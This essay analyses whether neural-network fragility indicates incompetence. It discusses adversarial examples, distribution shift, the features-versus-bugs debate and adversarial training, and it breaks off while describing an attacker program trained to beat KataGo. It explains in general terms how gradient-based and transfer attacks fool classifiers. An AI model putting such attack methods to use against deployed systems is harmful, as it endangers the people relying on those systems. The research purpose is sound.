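# Fragility of neural networks as a measure of incompetence

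## What does it mean to call fragility a measure of incompetence?

An engineered system is fragile when a small or seemingly irrelevant change makes it perform much worse. Fragility is also called brittleness, and its opposite is robustness. Artificial neural networks have a reputation for fragility. A network may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after an alteration that a person would hardly notice. In *A Case for Competent AI Systems*, Karlapalem (2023) concluded from this that a fragile AI system is an incompetent one, and that a good enough measure of fragility would show how competent a system is. The idea takes up one paragraph at the end of the related-work section of a short concept note, which reports no experiments.

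Karlapalem combines three claims in that paragraph. The first is that a fragile system is incompetent, "as it can fail often". The second is that a competent system can still become fragile and fail under certain circumstances. The third is that fragility, if properly formulated and measured, could quantify the competence of both a system's components and the whole system. This would be similar to sensitivity studies, which measure how much a result changes when its inputs change, and the note cites a 2010 book on sensitivity analysis for neural networks by Yeung and others.

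These propositions need different kinds of evidence. One fragile network that does its job well would refute the implication. The measurement proposal could still hold, because a quantity can be a useful sign of something without defining it, as body temperature is of infection.

The claim that fragility implies incompetence also appears to conflict with the concession that follows it, that a competent system can become fragile. If the implication holds, a competent system stops being competent when it becomes fragile. A self-driving car would then lose its competence when fog rolls in and regain it when the fog lifts. Karlapalem may mean this, since elsewhere in the note he writes of systems that become "distracted or fragile" because of their environment, their context or the data from their sensors, which suggests a passing state. But "fragile" may instead have two senses, a lasting trait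 in the implication and a temporary lapse in the concession. The note does not make clear which reading is correct.

### Capability, competency and the glass door

Karlapalem uses "capability" for what people expect a system to deliver and "competency" for what it does successfully. Weak implementation and testing create a gap between the two. A stemmer, a program that strips words down to their roots, may be 92 per cent accurate, but its competency lies in the circumstances under which it performs well, which the percentage doesn't describe. Competence in this sense is how successfully a system does its task across the conditions that the task includes. Linguists and philosophers often use the word for what a system could do if the obstacles to showing it were removed. That is better called underlying ability, and a system can have plenty of it and still fail at its task.

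The note's main illustration is a lawsuit, *Scott v. Liebman*, whose facts Greenhill (1966) set out for the Supreme Court of Texas. James Liebman was staying at the Tidelands Motor Inn in Houston, in a ground-floor room with a sliding door of clear, unmarked glass. He had used the door several times, in daylight as far as the evidence showed. At about half past nine one evening he left it open while he went to his car for a road map, and his wife, who was cold, shut it. Liebman came back looking straight at a business associate inside the room, walked into the glass and cut himself badly. With the lights on indoors and little light outside, the closed door was very hard to see.

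Karlapalem reads the accident as a gap between capability and competency. Liebman was able to avoid glass doors and believed he could handle the danger, but this time he did not detect it. A self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings has the same "glass door problem".

The court record makes the judgement on Liebman less obvious. The jury found that he had not failed to keep a proper lookout, and the majority of the court declined to hold him responsible for knowing how the door looked at night when his experience of it came from the daytime. It sent the case back for a new trial. Four justices dissented, arguing that every child who has looked from a dark lawn into a lighted room knows how hard it is to see the pane, and that the law should have charged Liebman with that knowledge. The justices were arguing about legal duty, but they disagreed about which conditions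 a guest who uses a glass door should be able to cope with. Deciding whether a machine's failure shows incompetence likewise requires first deciding which conditions belong to its task.

### Why neural networks are fragile, according to Johnson and Bullock

The note takes its notion of fragility from *Fragility in AIs Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Johnson and Bullock, 2023), an opinion article in Communications of the ACM. The article is mainly about neural network classifiers, functions that take in a list of numbers and return a label. For a photograph, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. The network passes them through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and outputs a transformed total. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

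A neural network learns to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign from many labelled examples, without anyone writing rules for it. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its current answers are. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, the network encodes its training examples in its connection weights and extrapolates from them to estimate outputs for new data.

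A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, but its label does not. Between a picture that the network labels "stop" and one that it labels "speed limit", there is a boundary where the two scores tie, and even a tiny change in the pixels switches the label if it crosses that boundary. This is close to Johnson and Bullock's definition of fragility. They place engineered systems on a continuum from robust to fragile, and call networks fragile partly because seemingly minor changes in the data can cause major shifts in classification. They write that networks trained in a laboratory often show this fault in real-world conditions. Their example of "hyper-fragility" is a network that has learned to recognise stop signs but fails when a small percentage of the pixels is different.

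Johnson and Bullock trace the fault to three features of ordinary networks, the first of which is passive input. Most networks take whatever data arrives and cannot look again. People shown an optical illusion in which concentric circles look like spirals can discover the circles by shifting their gaze or following a line with a finger. Animals do double-takes when something seems odd. Johnson and Bullock grant that brains are fragile too when they can only receive input.

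Uniformity is another proposed cause of fragility. Even a network with many layers is a single structure that learns in one way throughout. Shadows, a partly hidden animal or a few carefully chosen pixels may confuse a network that identifies dog breeds. An animal's visual system contains several networks with different anatomy, which process the same scene in parallel or in series, and the results from some can override those from others. Johnson and Bullock describe a woman who mistook a man's closed umbrella for an assault rifle in a photograph of a street demonstration in 2020. Other viewers, who noticed the rain and the lack of alarm among the police, did not make the mistake.

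Finally, the loss usually depends only on whether the network assigned the right label. Animals also learn whether acting on a classification has good results. A shopkeeper may be quite sure that a customer's $50 bill is genuine, but after the bank has rejected several such bills from that customer, he will stop relying on his eyes to judge them.

These comparisons with animal nervous systems are suggestive, but Johnson and Bullock report no experiment in which a network with one of these features proves more fragile than a network without it. They use the diagnoses chiefly to argue for remedies, such as combining several dissimilar networks. They say that fragile AIs can easily make faulty recommendations and decisions, which is a weaker claim than calling the networks incompetent. Karlapalem, not Johnson and Bullock, makes that further inference.

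### Altered inputs and altered conditions

The two examples show different kinds of fragility. The laboratory network is used in conditions that its training did not cover, while the stop-sign network is shown a familiar picture with a few altered pixels. Later research distinguishes the two and has separate terms for them.

A perturbation is any change, deliberate or accidental, to a system's inputs, weights or surroundings. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, take an input x with true label y and add a perturbation δ. They call x + δ an adversarial example if the network gives its highest score to a label other than y. To find the smallest such δ, attack programs typically follow the network's gradients, which show how each score responds to each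 pixel, and refine the change in many small steps. The definition assumes that y is still the right label for the altered picture because δ is small. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) state this assumption openly in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets in use, and it can occur without an adversary. It is behind many of the cases Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, in which models that are impressively accurate under training conditions fail in unexpected ways once deployed. A standard illustration is a network that appears to recognise cows perfectly but has learned to associate them with grass, and fails on a cow photographed somewhere else. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines brittleness as performance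 that degrades when inputs depart from the training distribution. It separates covariate shift, where unfamiliar inputs arrive but the task stays the same, from adversarial shift, where an agent picks the inputs to cause errors.

A system's operating distribution, which engineers call its operational profile, is the set of inputs it receives in use, together with how often each kind occurs. A road-sign reader might mostly receive images of clean signs in daylight, sometimes signs in rain, and almost never signs that someone has tampered with. Karlapalem called fragile systems incompetent because such a system "can fail often", a phrase that combines two claims needing separate evidence. An adversarial example proves that a network *can* fail, but finding out whether it fails *often* also requires knowing the operating distribution.

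### Which change, how large, and which output

Calling a network fragile is therefore incomplete, partly because it doesn't specify what is changed. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines robustness as the difference between a system's correctness before and after a perturbation to any of its components, including the data, the learning program and the software framework. Tests of language models usually vary the wording of the prompt, and *Brittlebench* (2026) calls the result brittleness. A network may withstand one kind of change but not another. Scionis and colleagues point out that a network robust to faint changes spread over the whole image might be substantially weaker against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

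The size of the change matters as much. Risse and colleagues give a toy example of two classifiers that both sort a small data set perfectly. If an attacker may move each point by a distance ε, the first classifier gets half the points wrong and the second gets none wrong. If the attacker may move each point by 2ε, the first still gets half wrong, but the second gets them all wrong.

They found the same reversal in real networks. They took five networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked them with changes of three sizes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change every value by one step. The table gives the share of test images that each network got wrong under attack.

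| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training (practice on attacked images) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Training with a robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Wide margins for one kind of change, plus adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wide margins for two kinds of change | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The network with adversarial training is the least fragile of the five at the smallest size but the second most fragile at the largest, after the one with standard training. All three sizes are common in the literature. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 conference papers on adversarial robustness and found that 12 gave results for only one size.

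A network's fragility ranking can depend on how large a change to the image the test permits. When Scionis and colleagues varied this size beyond the reference value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and all ten networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, moved by at least two. They recommend plotting the share of correct answers against the size of the change and comparing networks by their whole curves. These curves are still estimates, because a weak attack may miss a damaging change, so a network's measured fragility is a lower limit on its true worst case.

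A competent classifier cannot be required to have no fragile spots at all, as Hornischer (2026) shows in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* with the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the network labels a realistic picture "2", it must give the same label to every realistic picture within some fixed distance. Suppose also that one can gradually morph any realistic picture into any other through realistic pictures only. Now take a realistic picture that the network labels "2" and one that it does not, and connect them by a chain of realistic pictures, each within the fixed distance of the next. The requirement means that if the network labels one picture in the chain "2", it must label the next one "2" as well. It must then also label the last picture "2", which contradicts the assumption. The network can therefore meet the requirement only if it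 labels every realistic picture "2" or none of them.

Under those assumptions, every classifier that can tell digits apart is fragile somewhere. If one fragile spot were enough to make a system fragile, Karlapalem's implication would class every useful classifier as incompetent and so couldn't distinguish between them. Hornischer considers letting the distance vary from input to input or treating robustness as probabilistic, and finds the second option more promising. Under either option, the question becomes how fragile a classifier is and where.

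*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes measures of robustness that people easily confuse. Adversarial robustness is the chance of a correct answer under the most damaging change of a given size. Corruption robustness is the average chance of a correct answer under common image defects, such as noise and blur, weighted by approximately how often each occurs in the world. Perturbation robustness is also an average, but it compares the network's answer for the altered image with its answer for the original, not with the true label. A network that called every stop sign a speed limit sign, before and after the alteration, would get a perfect score on those images.

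Sensitivity, the amount by which an output changes per unit of perturbation, can also be computed without knowing whether any answer was right. This makes the glass door an awkward example for the note's proposal. When Liebman's wife shut the door, the scene in front of him barely changed, but the right thing to do changed completely. He carried on as before, so a sensitivity study would have found his behaviour stable even though it was now wrong.

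A measure that counts wrong answers as well as changed ones avoids this problem, but it may still not reduce to a single number. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026), which covers classifiers of structured records, defines fragility as several quantities because the failures it includes are not equivalent. A prediction may flip abruptly when a piece of evidence fails, lose support gradually, or survive partial damage to the evidence up to a certain severity and then change. The method combines these signals into a score for ranking predictions by brittleness, but keeps the separate quantities available for inspection.

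## Must a fragile system be incompetent?

Karlapalem calls a fragile system incompetent because it can fail often. How often it does fail depends on how often it meets the changes that defeat it. Suppose that a network mislabels 1 per cent of ordinary images and 90 per cent of images with a certain harmful perturbation, and let q be the share of perturbed images among all those it receives. Its total error rate is then

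0.01(1 − q) + 0.90q = 0.01 + 0.89q.

When one image in 10,000 has the perturbation (q = 0.0001), the network gets 1.009 per cent of its images wrong, and its fragility barely affects the error rate. When one image in five has it, the error rate is 18.8 per cent. An opponent who chooses every image can raise the rate to 90 per cent. The network's weights and fragility are the same in all three cases.

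Fragility therefore implies incompetence only if the harmful conditions are common or if someone who wants the network to fail chooses its inputs. Karlapalem warns elsewhere in his note that adversaries could feed false sensor data to AI systems to exploit their lack of competency. This warning applies to a program that screens email for fraud, because fraudsters write some of the emails, but it has little bearing on a program that sorts a museum's photographs of beetles.

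A fragile network can even be the better choice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) measured both error rates for two networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their attack could change a picture's 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, as long as the square root of the summed squares of the changes was at most 0.5. Spread evenly, such a change would alter each value by less than 1 per cent of the scale. The network with standard training misclassified 4.75 per cent of ordinary pictures and every attacked picture. The network with adversarial training, which was trained on attacked pictures, misclassified 9.17 per cent of ordinary pictures and 29.1 per cent of attacked ones. The table shows the total errors calculated from these rates with the same kind of formula.

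| Share of pictures under attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| 5.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 23.8% | 13.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 29.1% |

As long as attackers reach fewer than about six pictures in a hundred, the more fragile network makes fewer mistakes.

These sums weight all mistakes equally. In the first example, with one perturbed image in 10,000, mistakes on perturbed images would do as much total harm as all other mistakes if each were about 110 times as harmful. That is conceivable when a car misreads a stop sign, so a rare failure can still matter a great deal.

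Adding the missing premise removes the conflict between Karlapalem's first two claims. A fragile system is incompetent at a job in which the harmful changes are frequent or an opponent picks them. A competent system can fail under certain circumstances if those circumstances are a small and tolerable part of its job. The same network could therefore be incompetent at one job and competent at another. This reading fits his remark that a system's competency differs from any single instance of its working and accumulates over many scenarios. However, it makes his word "implies" too strong, because fragility then implies incompetence only when combined with facts about how people use the system.

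### A different task from the intended one

A better argument for the inference is that a network defeated by a trivial change may have learned a different task from the one its makers intended. This argument does not depend on how often the harmful conditions occur. The newsletter post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian was bareheaded. In the second case, the drone would do well on any test that resembled its training data, but putting a hat on a civilian would reveal the mistake.

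According to this argument, a single failure can discredit a long run of successes. The drone's good record depended on a coincidence between hats and soldiers. That coincidence could end at any time, so the drone's current q would be a poor guide to its future q.

The wrong task can be identified in the drone case, but seldom in adversarial examples, because the altered pixels usually look like faint noise. The noise may contain patterns that help predict labels, in which case the network has learned to classify by things people cannot see. Or it may only hit a weak spot in that one network, which would be poor evidence about what the network's successes depend on. Researchers call the predictive patterns "features" and the weak spots "bugs".

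### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Standard training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the labels of unaltered images.

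A simplified version of a model that they analyse shows why a network would rely on something so delicate. Suppose that a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements, each varying independently around its average in a bell curve. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses the first measurement alone gets 16 per cent of animals wrong. The best combination of the two gives the second measurement 40 times as much weight and gets 1.3 per cent wrong. But relying on the second measurement, which is the better evidence, also makes the classifier fragile. An attacker who can shift a measurement by 0.2 can give an average cat the second measurement of an average dog, and the error rate rises to 91 per cent.

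Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set in which what people see in a picture could not help a network predict its label. They first trained a standard network. Then they gave each training image a new label and searched for a small change, again within a distance of 0.5, that made the network give that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on only these altered pictures and new labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

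In one version they drew the new labels at random, so the visible content of a picture had almost no relation to its label. In a stricter version they changed each class's label to another by a fixed rule, so that all the dogs were labelled frogs, for instance. A network that learned from the visible content would learn to call dogs frogs, and would do worse than chance on ordinary photographs. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal groups, for which they allowed a distance of 3. The table shows the share of ordinary test photographs that the new networks labelled correctly.

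| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. The new networks had learned to recognise dogs fairly well from pictures in which no person could have found the relevant information. The changes that fooled the original network must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary dog pictures.

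Ilyas and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse experiment, giving a new network ordinary training on pictures filtered to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. The new network got 85.4 per cent of ordinary pictures and 21.9 per cent of attacked ones right, while a network trained the same way on the original pictures got none of the attacked ones right. So fragility comes partly from the data. The gain in robustness may be modest, however. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with a different attack, which could change every colour value by up to 8/255. Training on the filtered pictures gave 2.0 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training.

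The relabelling result supports both sides of the argument about competence. It counts against the idea that a network defeated by invisible changes classifies ordinary images correctly only by luck, since the features it relies on do predict the labels of photographs it has never seen. But it also supports the suspicion that the network has learned a different task. People sort these pictures by shape and fur, while the network relies partly on other features that happen to correlate with them in ordinary photographs. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises a comment by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who treat non-robust features as a special case of superficial correlations. If they are right, relying on these features could cause errors even without an attacker, whenever the correlation no longer holds.

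### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the result. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, although both were sceptical at first. In their comments, they discuss what the result proves.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that some of the learning came from visible content. An attack that pushes a dog picture towards "frog" may add a faint trace of real frog, and a network could learn from these traces over thousands of randomly labelled pictures. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on only ten features, all of which he could prove were robust. With the random labels, it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, well above guessing. (He compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10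 total was 63.3 per cent.) With the fixed-rule labels, it scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, as intended. The fixed-rule figures are therefore more reliable.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers can also find changes with no predictive content. In his tests, standard attacks that fooled one CIFAR-10 network also fooled a freshly trained one in 82.5 per cent of cases, so an attacker could practise on his own network. Nakkiran then searched for changes that fooled the target but did not fool ten similar networks. These fooled the target 99.3 per cent of the time but a new network only 1.7 per cent of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network labelled 2.8 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, against 33.2 per cent with standard attacks. It had learned the visible content rather than the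 changes, and gave the shifted labels 70.8 per cent of the time.

Nakkiran also built a task that has no delicate features to exploit. The network must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this and withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Yet when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility here came from memorising bad labels.

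In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this and deny having claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not remove the fragility, because the useful but delicate features would remain. They add that networks trained on the fixed-rule pictures follow these features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's replications only partly support this. When he measured changes by overall distance, his network gave the true label more often than the shifted one, by 33.2 to 27.3 per cent. When he instead limited the change to each colour value, it gave the shifted label more often, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent.

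The share of a network's fragility that comes from bugs seems to depend on how much the attacker changes the picture. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and counted an attack as a bug if it hardly changed the copies' outputs. By their loosest threshold, 39.6 per cent of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 3/255. The share fell to 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. They caution that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that the method assumes separately trained copies learn much the same features.

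Bugs are also easy to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to pictures altered to fool only one network, the network went back to the correct label in about 86 per cent of cases. Pictures altered by a standard attack kept their false label 95 per cent of the time under the same changes. If a camera's ordinary movements have a similar effect, a network can have many bugs and still seldom fail because of them, at least when nobody is attacking it.

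There is more doubt than the relabelling experiment suggests about whether the delicate, or non-robust, features are real knowledge. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a useful feature should also help under other ways of training. Besides training with labels, they tried three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for instance by filling in hidden patches. For each method, they divided the accuracy a network reached from one kind of feature alone by the accuracy it reached from complete pictures, then took the lowest of the four results. On CIFAR-10 the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This supports the argument from the wrong task, although the shortcuts can't be mere luck, since they work on new photographs.

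Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, find no consensus on the basic cause of adversarial examples and propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. If feature i overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ, activating it by δᵢ also activates the target by δᵢεᵢ. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and are each activated by 0.05, each contributes only 0.0025, but together they activate the target by 1.

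Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a larger image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition. If they are right, some fragility comes from storing a lot of knowledge in a small space. This would fit the relabelling result, since attacks would be made of overlapping useful features. But such a network would be fragile because it has learned a great deal and stores it too compactly, which is hardly what people mean by incompetence.

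### Performance and underlying ability

A speaker who loses track of a long sentence in a noisy room still knows the grammar of her language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies this distinction between performance and competence, or underlying ability, to machines. Machines that approach human accuracy also fail in strange ways that people do not, and the article examines when such failures reflect a deep difference in underlying ability and when they are only superficial.

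Two recent papers on language models also imply, on statistical grounds, that one failure is not enough to show that an ability is missing. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a model may fail a test item because its output is unstable, the question is ambiguous, or the scoring program misread the answer. The paper therefore treats a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar items. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it is above a set threshold, which rules out lucky guesses, and as out of reach only if that probability is practically zero.

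An ordinary image classifier, though, gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, so an adversarial failure is not a fluke of this sort. Anyone defending the classifier's competence has to argue that something about the altered picture kept an existing ability from showing.

This defence can excuse any failure, because someone can always say that the machine had the ability and something got in the way. The newsletter post about the drone is open to a similar complaint. It blames misalignment for the false statements that language models make up, on the grounds that a model can write "I don't know" but training rewarded it for guessing. A reader asked why any departure from ideal behaviour, even in ordinary buggy software, would not then count as misalignment.

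The defence that an obstacle hid the ability is worth taking seriously only if it can fail. Anyone who makes it should be able to name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and show that performance recovers. The flips and crops that Crawford and colleagues applied come close to such a test. Bug-type attacks mostly stopped working, which suggests that the network could recognise the object and that a precise arrangement of pixels had got in the way. Standard attacks mostly kept working, and the network returned to the correct label only 4.5 per cent of the time, so the defence is much weaker for those failures.

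If an obstacle is part of the job, a system that cannot cope with it is not competent at that job, whatever it could do without the obstacle. Why it fails matters more to an engineer deciding what to repair. A system that has the ability but fails to show it may need only better conditions or a second look at the input, while a system that lacks the ability needs different training.

### People can be fooled too

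Johnson and Bullock's article in Communications of the ACM includes circles that look like spirals, one of many "lures" that can be well-crafted or naturally occurring. They write that such lures can trick any animal. If a system were incompetent because a small, well-chosen change could fool it, no human would be competent at seeing.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do, and argues that critics examine the machine's score far more sceptically than the human one. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, also use a case study to show how taking human vision as the reference point can distort the interpretation of results.

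ZME Science's *Humans and computers can be fooled by the same tricky images* reports research from psychologist Chaz Firestone's group in which people sometimes chose the same wrong label as a machine for ambiguous images made to fool machines, such as ones resembling television static. This is weaker evidence of shared fragility than it may seem, because someone who picks the machine's label for a patch of static can still see that it is static.

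People and networks can both be fooled, but that does not make them equally fragile, because a typical adversarial example fools the network and leaves a human viewer in no doubt. Ilyas and colleagues answer that this comparison relies on a human standard. A change is called small because people barely notice it, but it may be large by the measure that best separates the classes, as the shift of 0.2 was for the second measurement of the cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may overlook such features because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. A network that uses these patterns may be fully competent at predicting the labels of untouched photographs, but it is not competent at a job that requires it to agree with people about photographs that someone may have altered.

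People also adjust to the risk of being fooled. Johnson and Bullock describe how humans trade speed for accuracy, and propose that an AI system should likewise take a second look more readily where lures are common. Such a system would respond to q itself. Its classifier could be as fragile as before, but the whole system would fail less often, provided that its confidence drops when something is wrong. Many adversarial examples are dangerous because confidence doesn't drop. Crawford and colleagues note that these examples can trick a network into giving wrong answers confidently.

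## How do competent networks fail under particular conditions?

An accurate network can fail because many tiny changes to its input add up, because its training hardly covered the situation, or because the conditions of use have changed. Engineers usually estimate a network's accuracy on examples they collected along with the training data but did not train it on, and this test seldom reveals such failures. Some are easy to find in other ways, but others stayed hidden for years.

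### Many tiny changes that add up

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and gives one label if the score is above zero and another if it is below. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel in a 100-by-100 greyscale image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If every input changed by 0.01, up or down, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, hardly anyone would notice. Each change would move the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

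An attacker who knows the weights will raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the rest. Together, the 10,000 contributions then raise the score by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they almost cancel. The sum of n random steps of equal size typically ends up about √n steps from where it started, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

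The random and chosen perturbations alter every pixel by the same amount, but the chosen one has a hundred times the effect. A system's average-case sensitivity is the typical change in its output under random perturbations, and its worst-case sensitivity is the largest change that any perturbation of the same size can cause. A network with low average-case sensitivity can withstand random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation.

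If a picture's score is 0.5, for instance, random changes of this size have less than a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of pushing it below zero. An attacker can do so with changes of just over 0.005 per pixel. Even without knowing all the weights, he succeeds with changes of 0.01 if he guesses slightly more than three-quarters of their signs correctly. This may help explain why attacks designed for one network often fool another, as they did in Nakkiran's tests.

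The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. In the table, the weights shrink as inputs are added, so that random changes of 0.01 per input always have the same typical effect.

| Inputs | Size of each weight | Typical change in score | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

For very small changes to its input, a real network's scores behave much like a simple weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that the gradients that make networks trainable also make them easy to attack. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while an attacker uses them to adjust the pixels and raise it.

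Szegedy and others reported adversarial examples in image networks in 2014, and researchers still disagree about the cause. A University of Iowa notice (2026) describes a mathematical analysis by Weiyu Xu, Ziqing Lu and others, who also find that resistance to attack can weaken as the number of inputs grows. They show that a network's worst-case robustness can be much lower than an ideal classifier's, so the number of inputs is not the whole explanation. Lu attributes the difference to compression, meaning that a trained network effectively uses only a small subset of the meaningful features in a picture. On this account, the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in training data are only part of the cause.

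Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such weaknesses completely. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and others trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and along most of its axes it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one rather than between them, so the network mislabeled points at the ends of those axes. A random point in such a space almost never lies near a single axis, so the errors along different axes cancel out. Random testing therefore hardly ever finds a mistake, but an attacker who follows the gradient can.

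Testers have to search for the worst case, because adding random noise to the test pictures only measures average-case sensitivity. Adversarial training includes this search in the training itself. Aleksander Madry and others formulated it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find, for each training picture, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The search repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and brings the picture back within the permitted distance if it has gone too far. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the loss on these altered pictures.

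Madry and others tried adversarial training on handwritten digits. Their network resisted attack until the permitted changes were large enough to alter the digit, for instance by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Attacks that did not rely on ordinary gradients could still defeat it. Photographs are harder. Crawford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and it got more than a third of them wrong. A network that fails under attack may still be good at its ordinary task, like the standard network in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues.

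People's eyesight is also more sensitive to worst-case changes than to average ones. Guy Gaziv and others used adversarially trained networks to design changes to photographs, then showed the altered photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Changes with an overall size of up to 30, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130, altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift each colour value by about 8 per cent of its range, far more than it takes to fool a standard network.

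### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. An attacker can influence a Go program only by making legal moves, not by slightly changing thousands of numbers at once. These moves can still lead to situations that the program has rarely encountered.

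KataGo, released free in 2019, is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network takes a board position, gives each possible next move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. A larger search, measured in "visits", generally makes it play better. KataGo learned by playing more than 50 million games against itself.

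In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could feed positions into KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers started it against weaker versions of KataGo that did no search. Once it was winning more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they increased KataGo's search.

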